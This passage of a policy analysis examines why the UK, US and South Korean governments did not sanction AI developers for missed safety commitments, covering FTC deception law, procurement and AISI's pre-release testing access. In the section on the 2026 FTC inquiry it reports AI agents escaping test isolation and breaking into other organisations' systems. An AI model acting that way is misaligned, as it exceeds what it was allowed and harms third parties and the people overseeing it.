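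Whether Google broke its commitments on the model card is less clear. It had promised such reports to the White House and in Seoul, and Nolan and Kahn judged that the White House promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. But like OpenAI with GPT-4o, Google could say that it had promised no date and did eventually publish. Google had also labelled the first public version "experimental" and tied the fullest report to the final version, as if the real release were still to come. The parliamentarians were right to reject that distinction, since the public could already use the model. But the governments had not defined deployment, which left Google room to argue the point.

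Google did worst on disclosure. Under the "if at all" clause of the Seoul text, it could have kept its promise by admitting that AISI had not seen Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Google said nothing about this in early April, left the testers unnamed on 28 April, and named AISI only in August. It is hard to see why the information was commercially sensitive in April if Google could give it to a journalist in August.

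So the British government could have publicly identified at least one shortfall without overstating what the commitments required. It could have said, in one sentence of a written answer, that Google promised to say whether governments had tested its models and had not yet done so for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other companies besides Google also had late or thin reports that spring. Nolan and Kahn note that the system card for OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that carries out research on the web, appeared weeks after the product. They also report criticism that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was short and lacked detail. According to Nolan, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. The argument has some basis, since the promises mainly concern the most capable models, but it leaves each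 company to decide which of its own products count. The British government has made no known public comment on any of these cases.

### After the letter

The government is not known to have responded publicly to the letter. Google's conduct seems to have improved anyway. In a written question of January 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the questioner assumed that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3, the successor model, before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, by then the responsible minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

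This turned the January 2025 position into something close to a general rule that the government would not disclose which companies were keeping the Bletchley promise. The public would be unable to tell a company that refused access from one that cooperated fully, so refusing would do little damage to a company's reputation.

Ministers applied the rule unevenly. In May 2026 one MP argued in the Commons that relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient, and another asked about engagement with Anthropic. Narayan then volunteered that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, and named Anthropic's Mythos as an example, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. So the government was willing to discuss access to a particular model when the news was good. "Engaged with" is a looser term than "tested", and Narayan did not say which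 models AISI had examined or for how long.

In the same session Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained that AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that a number of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. He did not mention xAI's voluntary promises, although xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and been slow to complete its framework. Another MP asked where the government's AI bill was. Ministers had said the bill's binding requirements would build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). By September, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor's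 *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### South Korea

None of the British and American accounts cited above mentions a South Korean response to any of the shortfalls. This is weak evidence that Seoul did not respond, because the accounts are in English, focus mainly on London, Google and xAI, and could easily have missed a remark by a Korean official.

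Seoul had less reason than London to take up the Gemini case. The Bletchley arrangement gave the British institute the leading role in testing, and Google's home government under the Seoul text is the United States. Seoul had more reason to act on the framework deadline, because it applied to two Korean companies. Naver's framework was on METR's list by March 2025, but Samsung was still missing from the list in December, ten months after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit.

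## Explanation one: governments had no legal power to punish

Samsung missed the deadline for its safety framework, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, but no statute in the United States, Britain or South Korea required either company to keep its promises at the time. Governments need a legal basis to fine a company, and a public promise does not usually provide one. According to this explanation, officials restated their expectations because they could do little else.

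### The case that governments were powerless

Governments normally need a statute or a contract to make a company's promises binding. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, has such a statute. Its agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable, according to a former CFIUS negotiator writing in Homeland Security Newswire (*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*). The former negotiator finds nothing in the White House Accord that legally compels anyone, and likens it to the 2023 commitments.

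No American agency approves AI models before release, so in 2023 the Biden White House could not offer a company permission to launch in return for a binding agreement. The testing bodies AISI and CAISI cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or impose a fine.

The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed much of this before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could stop companies from deploying an AI system if someone had found serious risks during its development. According to the uncorrected transcript in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the only obvious example he could name was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions that an organisation must meet before it lets a machine make certain decisions about people. In most other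 areas, he said, regulators check after a product's release whether it complied with the law.

Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval in advance. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet, and that Britain had AISI to assess models before release and help developers reduce the risks. Chakrabarti later told him that none of the three regulators that had appeared before the committee could refuse a new AI product, and he did not dispute it.

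So a British official who learned in March 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving it to AISI had no authority to stop the release. The government had chosen not to seek that authority. In the same session Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked whether ministers planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan answered that its access to unreleased models was unparalleled and that he had seen no reason to change its design, though he would keep the question under review. Ministers were willing to seek other powers over AI. Narayan described asking Parliament for powers over chatbots because ministers had found a possible gap in the Online Safety Act.

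### How the FTC treats a broken promise

The United States already had a law that reaches some broken promises. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and a promise can fall under it without being legally binding. A company often has wide freedom over what it promises in its privacy policy, for example, but the FTC has spent more than two decades bringing cases against companies that broke those promises. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress, and the FTC (2016) later restated it in one sentence. A case goes roughly like this:

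1. **Representation.** The FTC identifies a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. It need not be an advertisement with a false number in it. Among the examples that the FTC gave in 1983 is "failure to perform promised services".
2. **Audience.** The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the statement. If a company aims it at a particular group, the FTC takes the viewpoint of that group.
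3. **Materiality.** The statement must matter to the consumer, which means that it would probably affect what the person does or decides about the product.
4. **Harm.** The FTC does not have to show that anyone lost money. A legal note from the American advertisers' association ANA states that a claim must be material to the decision to buy or use a product, but that the agency need not prove actual injury. Someone who would have chosen differently if told the truth has already suffered the relevant harm.
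5. **Remedy.** Most cases end in a settlement, in which the company accepts an order to stop the deception and often agrees to outside audits. If it then breaks the order, the FTC can seek civil penalties.

The FTC has a harder time fining a company for a first deception, and usually needs a specific rule against the conduct. Commissioner Christine Wilson objected in a dissent that a draft rule on subscription marketing would open the way to civil penalties for any material misrepresentation about a product sold by subscription. Facebook paid no fine in 2011, when it settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

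### Applying the test to a missed model card

If the FTC had opened a case over Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, it could have started from a representation, Google's promise to report on significant new models. The promise had no date, so the FTC would have had to argue that a reasonable person takes it to mean a report at release. A company that never published a report would be easier to pursue.

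A bigger difficulty is that most people who use Gemini have probably never heard of the White House commitments, and a promise can't mislead someone who doesn't know about it. Corporate buyers and software developers, some of whom read model cards, would be more plausible victims. Even then, Google could say that it made the promise to a government as a matter of public policy, not to sell anything. The FTC can police only commercial speech under these rules, and it is debatable whether a White House pledge counts. The same pledge on a product page, or in a sales presentation to a bank, would be much easier to treat as commercial.

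The case would most likely fail on materiality. The agency would need evidence that the missing system card changed decisions, such as a survey in which corporate customers said they would have waited or bought from a rival. GPT-4o was widely used before its system card came out, which would make this harder to show.

By contrast, a breach of the promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit would be simple to prove, because the promise had a deadline and anyone could see who had missed it. But this breach, the clearest of the Seoul commitments, is also one of the least likely to have deceived a customer. Probably few people chose a Samsung phone because Samsung had promised to define thresholds for severe AI risks.

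A false claim about testing would make a better case than a missing document. If a company falsely told hospitals that a government institute had tested its model before release, the claim would be specific, commercial and probably important to the buyer. Misleading omissions count too. In August 2025, Google cited AISI's checks of Gemini 2.5 without giving their timing, but it did so in a comment to the press and was more open with another outlet, so the omission would be a weak basis for a federal case.

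The FTC has accepted that broken promises about AI can lead to a deception case. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a company could face action for promising a neutral chatbot and then secretly steering its answers towards an ideology, as Mint's *Everyone should be deeply suspicious* (2026) reports. The proposal deals with political bias, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that promised a safety test and skipped it.

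### What the FTC could do without a winning case

A case over one late model card might well have failed, but the FTC can investigate without a winning case. It can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that compels a company to hand over documents or testify while the agency decides whether to sue. The FTC had already started an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023, the year of the White House commitments. According to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, the agency sent a 20-page letter about security practices, personal data and the development of OpenAI's models. The inquiry is not known to have led to a case.

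A similar letter to Google in April 2025 would have taken up the company's lawyers' time and caused it some embarrassment. It would also have established when AISI received the model, which British ministers declined to say.

The Biden White House did not order such a letter because the FTC was then an independent commission, and presidents did not direct its cases. The White House could have publicly referred a complaint to the FTC, or an official could have remarked that broken promises might interest the agency, but the commissioners would have decided whether to act. A Supreme Court decision has since made the FTC as answerable to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* (Perlman, 2026).

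Two people who have chaired the FTC argue that existing law already gives officials considerable power over AI companies. *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, NPR, 2026) covers an opinion piece by Lina Khan, chair under Biden, urging officials to use existing laws against the AI giants. *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* (ChannelNews) reports that Andrew Ferguson, Trump's chair, said in early September 2026 that there were more than enough laws to govern AI. Their agreement despite serving under rival presidents lends the point some weight. But Khan ran the FTC for the first eighteen months of the White House commitments, and the agency is not known to have brought a case over any of them. *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (ABC News, 2026)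 reports that she has also called on Congress to help regulate AI, so she evidently does not think existing law covers everything.

### The reporting duty that Trump revoked

For almost fifteen months, the US government also legally required part of what the companies had promised. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected model weights and what their red-teaming had found. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which was probably more than any model on the market had used when Biden signed it.

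In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. It had not made the rule final when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

This duty would not have solved the missing model cards, because the reports went to officials and a developer could comply fully without publishing anything. But it shows that a president could turn some voluntary promises into obligations without waiting for Congress, at least for the largest models, as Biden did within about three months of the July 2023 announcement. After January 2025, Washington lacked this power partly because a new president had given it up without creating an equivalent duty.

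### Government contracts

A government can set conditions as a customer even where it has no power to regulate. Narayan told the human rights committee that British departments buy software through standard contracts with strict mandatory clauses on data protection, information security, auditability and fairness. A clause requiring suppliers of frontier models to keep their Seoul commitments would have been a modest addition. The commitments would then no longer have been purely voluntary, and the government could have acted on a missed framework as a breach of contract.

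Such a clause affects only companies that want to sell to the state. It would also have to be in place before the shortfall, because procurement rules restrict how far officials can exclude a bidder for reasons unconnected with the contract. Cancelling a useful service over a late document would hurt the department that relied on it.

The American government spends far more, but it doesn't appear to have made keeping safety promises a condition of its purchases. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, two months after xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. The government was willing to use its buying power for other ends. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, in a dispute over the limits the company placed on military uses of its models, and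 Anthropic sued. Whatever the courts decide, the order shows that the administration believed it had leverage as a customer.

### British consumer law

Britain's rules on misleading customers have in one respect dealt more directly with broken commitments than the American ones. Under regulations in force from 2008 until April 2025, a trader could be acting unlawfully if it told customers it was bound by a code of conduct and then broke a commitment in that code. The commitment had to be firm and verifiable, and the breach had to be likely to change what an average consumer decided to buy.

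The promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit was firm and verifiable. It is arguable whether the Seoul commitments amounted to a code of conduct, and whether the signatories had told customers they were bound by it. The final condition raises the same difficulty as materiality does in the United States, because a prosecutor or regulator would have to persuade a court that shoppers cared about the promise.

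The Competition and Markets Authority was the regulator best placed to act, but when the Paris deadline passed it still had to go to court to enforce consumer law. Since April 2025, a new Act has allowed it to decide consumer cases itself and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. It is not known to have opened a case about the Seoul commitments.

Ministers do not seem to have considered using consumer law to enforce the commitments either. When Lord Murray of Blidworth asked Narayan in February 2026 how people could get redress for harm caused by AI, the minister mentioned civil claims, data protection, online safety and employment law. Murray then raised consumer protection and suggested that its adequacy was a concern. Narayan declined to answer for the Justice Ministry but agreed that the government should watch the question very closely.

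### The FTC inquiry of 2026

The FTC began using its powers against the leading AI developers in 2026, after a series of incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as searching websites or running code. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents* also reports that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government health portal, that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a testing contractor left it with internet access.

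On 30 September, the day after the companies signed the White House Accord, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI's dangers to consumers (Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). According to the New York Times, the inquiry relies on the ban on unfair and deceptive practices and is expected to look at harm from rogue agents. The official told Reuters that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies before the incidents, and that the attack on Hugging Face made the matter more urgent.

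A few days earlier, Ferguson had objected to talk of agents that "break loose" and said that reviews of the records showed systems following instructions, according to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. On that view, the developer is responsible for the harm. He also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. This idea is closer to the voluntary commitments, which include promises to share information about risks, though he did not mention the commitments.

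The inquiry has moved quickly compared with the earlier silence. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The marketing materials could contain the safety claims that a deception case needs. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). As of 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and no dates for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

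The inquiry is already expensive for the companies. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This is the nearest thing to a sanction by a government that had obtained safety promises. But it does not meet the definition, because no FTC official is known to have said the agency is acting over a missed voluntary commitment. The inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, and the agency may yet conclude that nobody broke the law. The FTC also does not want to slow the companies down, and an official quoted by ChannelNews said, "We are not telling them to stop."

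State governments, which had no part in the voluntary commitments, have gone further with similar laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки* reports that California later sued the company for allegedly building a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. It also reports a criminal investigation in Arizona. None of these cases has established that OpenAI broke the law, but the states evidently believe they can challenge a company's public statements about safety in court.

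### How much lack of power explains

Lack of legal power explains much of why governments did not impose fines or bans. Neither AISI nor CAISI could do so, and British and American consumer law was poorly suited to enforcing promises that few customers had read. A cautious government lawyer in 2025 could reasonably have advised against suing Google over a model card that was a few weeks late. The explanation is stronger for Britain, where no regulator could block a release, than for the United States.

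A lack of legal power is a weaker explanation for why investigations never took place. The FTC inquiry of 2026 relies on a ban on deceptive practices that was already in force when the companies went to the White House in July 2023. The agency could have demanded documents about missed promises at any time since then, as it did from OpenAI about data and security in 2023. It acted on a large scale only after AI agents had started breaking into other people's systems.

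The lack of legal power does not explain why governments rarely used the mildest sanctions. A minister needs no statute to publicly name a company that fell short or to leave it off an invitation list, so governments that did neither must have had some other reason.

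## Explanation two: governments needed the developers' cooperation

Officials may have said little about shortfalls because they wanted the same companies' cooperation. The British government relies on AI developers to let it test their models before release, and no law requires them to do so. A developer that officials embarrassed in public might stop cooperating.

### What a testing institute needs from a developer

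To test a frontier model before release, AISI has to get it from the developer, because no one else has it yet. AISI also needs a version with the safeguards switched off. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and testers who get a refusal learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Finally, AISI needs the developer's engineers to set up access, explain how the system works and fix the problems testers find.

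Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that a company can withhold this cooperation without legal penalty, and that only legislation would change that. A company could also cooperate less without refusing outright, for example by handing over a model two days before launch instead of two weeks, or by answering questions slowly, and outsiders would see no difference.

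Developers have still provided many models for testing. In a written answer of October 2025, republished by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan described the testing as a "voluntary collaboration" and said that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023.

The American institute, CAISI, started in much the same way, with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, but the terms on which it now gets models are less clear. According to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*, Narayan in August 2026 called Britain's early access "really, really unique", shared only with the United States, which can already test AI under military rules. An Associated Press report, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, and gives it a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation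 and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What a rebuke might cost

An invented example shows why an official might keep quiet. Suppose a developer plans four more releases, and AISI values the chance to test each one at 10. Publicly rebuking the company for a missed promise would be worth 8 to the government, because the company and its rivals would probably take later promises more seriously. If the company retaliated by ending all access, the government would lose 4 × 10 = 40. The rebuke is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 8/40, or 20%.

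The answer depends heavily on what the company would do and on how much access it was going to give anyway:

| How the company might respond | Value at risk | The rebuke pays if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| It withholds all four models | 40 | 20% |
| It withholds only the next model | 10 | 80% |
| It withholds all four, but was only 50% likely to share each of them | 20 | 40% |
| It and a similar company both withhold all four | 80 | 10% |

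Officials have no good way to estimate these chances, and a cautious one would tend to overestimate them. If a leading developer stopped sending models, everyone in Whitehall would notice and know whom to blame. The benefit of a rebuke is much harder to see, since it would be a few reports published on time that might otherwise have been late.

Companies also have something to lose by withdrawing. AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and developers get that work free. Google cited AISI's checks in its defence when parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro. No developer is known to have threatened to cut off access over criticism, so the chance of retaliation may have been well under 20%, though officials could still have feared it.

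### What ministers said about AISI's legal status

If ministers valued access this highly, they might also have avoided giving AISI legal powers that the companies disliked. Their answers to Parliament moved in that direction during 2025. When an MP asked in March about regulatory powers for the institute, including enforcement, the minister Feryal Clark spoke of a clear ambition to legislate on the most powerful AI systems (Parallel Parliament). Asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, she did not mention such a law and said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar answer in October, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a separate entry).

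In the July answer, Clark said that good regulation would speed up the adoption of AI. This is an argument about growth, and Clark did not mention access to models.

Narayan came closer to this explanation in February 2026, when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw no need to change AISI's design. He judged the design by AISI's access to unreleased models, and did not think improving that access required reform. He held this view even though Dame Chi Onwurah had just reminded him that, according to AISI's own December 2025 report, testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

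So the minister judged the institute's legal status by how many models it could get access to, as one would expect from a government that put access first. But he did not say that a statute would scare companies away, and nobody had asked him about broken promises. His reasoning also had a weakness, because good access under a voluntary arrangement is poor evidence that it will last, and that access lapsed about six months later.

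By August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Narayan was more open to a law. He told Reuters that the government would look at regulation to force testing before deployment if that became the right mechanism.

### How AISI lost access in September 2026

The US government had begun to control who could use the most powerful American models before AISI lost access to any of them. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, a minister said that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. A peer pointed out that President Trump had since given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw both models from everyone except American citizens. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was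 dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and did not give it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although it had given access to similar American bodies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic's announcement, however, said only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

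On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee requested in July. He asked for a reply by 15 September (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Byrne did not mention Mythos 5.1.

De Zoete did mention it in a letter to Byrne that month. He wrote that Anthropic "made clear at the time of the release" that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that AISI was in daily conversation with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he said the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

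The letter departed from Narayan's position in January, when he refused to give a running commentary on which models AISI could see. De Zoete named Anthropic and confirmed that it had not supplied a particular model. But he also gave the company's excuse and did not call the refusal a breach, so the letter fell well short of a public finding.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. "They're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

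A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The government's public statement played it down, saying that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and both companies, and criticised none of them. The timing was awkward because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week proposing AISI for a leading role in international AI safety.

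### How access returned

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Butcher (2026) relays the story in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* and calls the outcome a big win for Britain.

Narayan confirmed some of this the next day in a speech at Imperial College London. According to The Indian Express, he said AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He did not name the other models, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. When asked about it, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

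Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted about six weeks. It affected at least one important model from a company that had previously been reliable.

### Whether criticism cost AISI its access

The episode shows that a developer can easily withhold a model and that the British government could do little about it. The reported cause was an American security policy, so the episode is not evidence that criticism makes developers withdraw.

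The Mythos case could also be read as Anthropic's reaction to unflattering findings that AISI published about the company in August. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that, after Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its agents, the institute described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 in a blog post. Anthropic withheld the next version from the institute weeks later. Politico reported the White House request more than three weeks after the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether Washington had made it by 1 September.

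Retaliation is still a less likely explanation than an American restriction. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, which would make little sense as a punishment for one institute, and the White House request also covered OpenAI. Anthropic had already disclosed the break-ins itself, so the blog post can't have been much of a surprise. An American restriction explains all of this more simply, given that Washington had already cut off foreign users in June.

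AISI does not seem to have lost access over its other public criticism either. Narayan boasted of its unparalleled access two months after the report that found every system's safeguards inadequate. On 30 November 2026, with testing under way again, the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). It is too early to know how the companies will react.

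These examples offer limited evidence of how a company would react to a government rebuke. Developers submit models so that testers can find faults, and a report that every system failed embarrasses no company in particular. A company might react more sharply if the government criticised its conduct by accusing it of breaking a promise, but British ministers have never made such an accusation.

The closest test of whether public criticism would end a developer's cooperation came from outside the government. After the parliamentarians' letter of August 2025, Google apparently still let AISI test Gemini 3 before release. The criticism may have improved cooperation, although ministers had carefully stayed out of the argument.

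### Silence towards companies with little to withhold

If officials kept quiet to protect access, they should have been freer to criticize companies that gave AISI nothing. IBM, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi all missed the Paris deadline for a safety framework, and none of them is known to have been supplying AISI with unreleased frontier models. The British government therefore had almost no access to lose, yet it named none of them.

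Officials might have worried that leading developers would see a public list of companies that fell short as a warning, even if they were not on it. They might also have thought it unfair to criticise Samsung while saying nothing about Google. Still, the explanation has a serious problem, because the missed frameworks were the clearest shortfalls and many of the companies responsible had little to bargain with.

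The timing also fits this explanation poorly. A government with more access to models has more to lose, so the British government should have become more reluctant to speak out as AISI's relationships with developers improved. But it was already silent in spring 2024, when three of the four leading developers had reportedly not given AISI any model before release. It might have been hoping for future access, but then the explanation would fit both a government with plenty of access and one with almost none, and would be difficult to test.

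This explanation fits Washington less well. The White House had no testing arrangement to protect when it first overlooked shortfalls in 2023 and early 2024, because its institute had no such agreements until August 2024. By 2026 the administration could cut off foreign users at short notice, and its request was apparently enough to make Anthropic leave out a partner it had worked with for years. According to enikos.gr, the companies had to choose between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the White House. A government with that much leverage has little reason to fear that developers will stop cooperating, yet it did not press them on the 2023 promises.

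The explanation is therefore strongest for Britain, where it fits the government's handling of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta much better than its handling of Samsung or IBM.

### Whether a tester should also be a regulator

The mechanism depends on the same government both needing developers' models and judging whether they kept their promises. An obvious remedy is to separate these roles, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued when the Labour government was planning an AI bill. It proposed a statute that would make AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, without regulatory powers. The paper argued that becoming a regulator "would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body". It compared AISI to the National Physical Laboratory, which sets measurement standards but does not police compliance,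 and to the National Data Guardian, which gives guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers.

The think tank drew up the paper with people from industry, academia and civil society, so its emphasis on industry's trust is unsurprising. But the underlying point is sound, because a developer that expects its test results to be used as evidence against it will share less and have its lawyers review everything first.

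Separating the tester from the regulator protects access only if companies do not blame the tester for what the regulator does. The Tony Blair Institute also wanted AISI to be able to share relevant information with regulators and the public, partly to help regulators hold developers accountable for breaking their safety commitments. Developers would soon notice where the information was going, so the arrangement would need clear rules about what AISI passes on, and some companies might still hold back.

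Britain so far has no regulator with powers over frontier models, and AISI is part of the government. The minister who would rebuke a developer is therefore also responsible for the institute that might lose that developer's cooperation. Even without a new regulator, an official outside AISI could have published the list of missing safety frameworks, and ministers could then have truthfully told developers that the institute was not involved.

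The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, has called for a statutory right of access instead. A company could then no longer lawfully withhold its next model in response to a rebuke. In the invented example, an official could criticise Google over a model card with less risk of losing access to the next Gemini. But a law can secure access to the model more easily than the rest of what AISI needs. A company could comply to the letter while its engineers did the minimum, and a test without their help would be slower and probably worse.

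A legal right of access would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Britain's main leverage over a foreign developer is that it can set conditions for doing business in the country, and Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone there. Anthropic's managers would also have faced conflicting demands from London and Washington, and most of the company's important customers, staff and regulators are American. Such a right might have worked better for models on general sale, because a developer that refused a test would have had to give up its British customers.

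Australia has chosen a version of separation with compulsory testing. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the government announced plans for a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties", with technical expertise from Australia's AI safety institute. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. The government has not yet published a draft law or defined which companies it would cover, so developers have had little to object to.

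Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a way to reduce Britain's dependence without a new law. They want AISI to do more work that does not require privileged access, such as improving its open-source testing software, setting requirements for private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI developers are doing. AISI would then lose less if a developer stopped sending it models, so ministers could be blunter.

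The government has continued to invest in the existing arrangement. In October it announced a further £120 million for AISI (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). At the end of November Burnham told MPs that AI might soon develop faster than people could control it, and called for independent experts to check how developers manage the risks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models, though they were free to decline.

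## Explanation three: governments put growth and competition first

The British government wanted AI developers to let it test unreleased models, but ministers also hoped the companies would invest in Britain and make public services cheaper. President Trump wanted American developers to stay ahead of their Chinese rivals. According to this explanation, officials tolerated shortfalls because public rebukes, and the rules that might follow them, would endanger those gains.

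### What ministers expected from AI

In November 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke to Keir Starmer's cabinet, which had been in office for four months and was facing spending cuts. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that Hassabis told ministers AI would bring economic growth and take over much of the civil service's paperwork. Simon Case, then the country's most senior civil servant, recalled the ministers' reaction as "This is the way out of this problem."

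The Tony Blair Institute estimated that AI could save the government £37 billion a year, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary until September 2025, later spoke of "a £45bn jackpot" for the public sector. These were forecasts, and the government's own adviser Matt Clifford had warned that such savings would require tearing up and rebuilding parts of the state. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, still made AI one of three "big choices" in her plan for growth in March 2026, and said Britain should adopt it faster than any other major economy.

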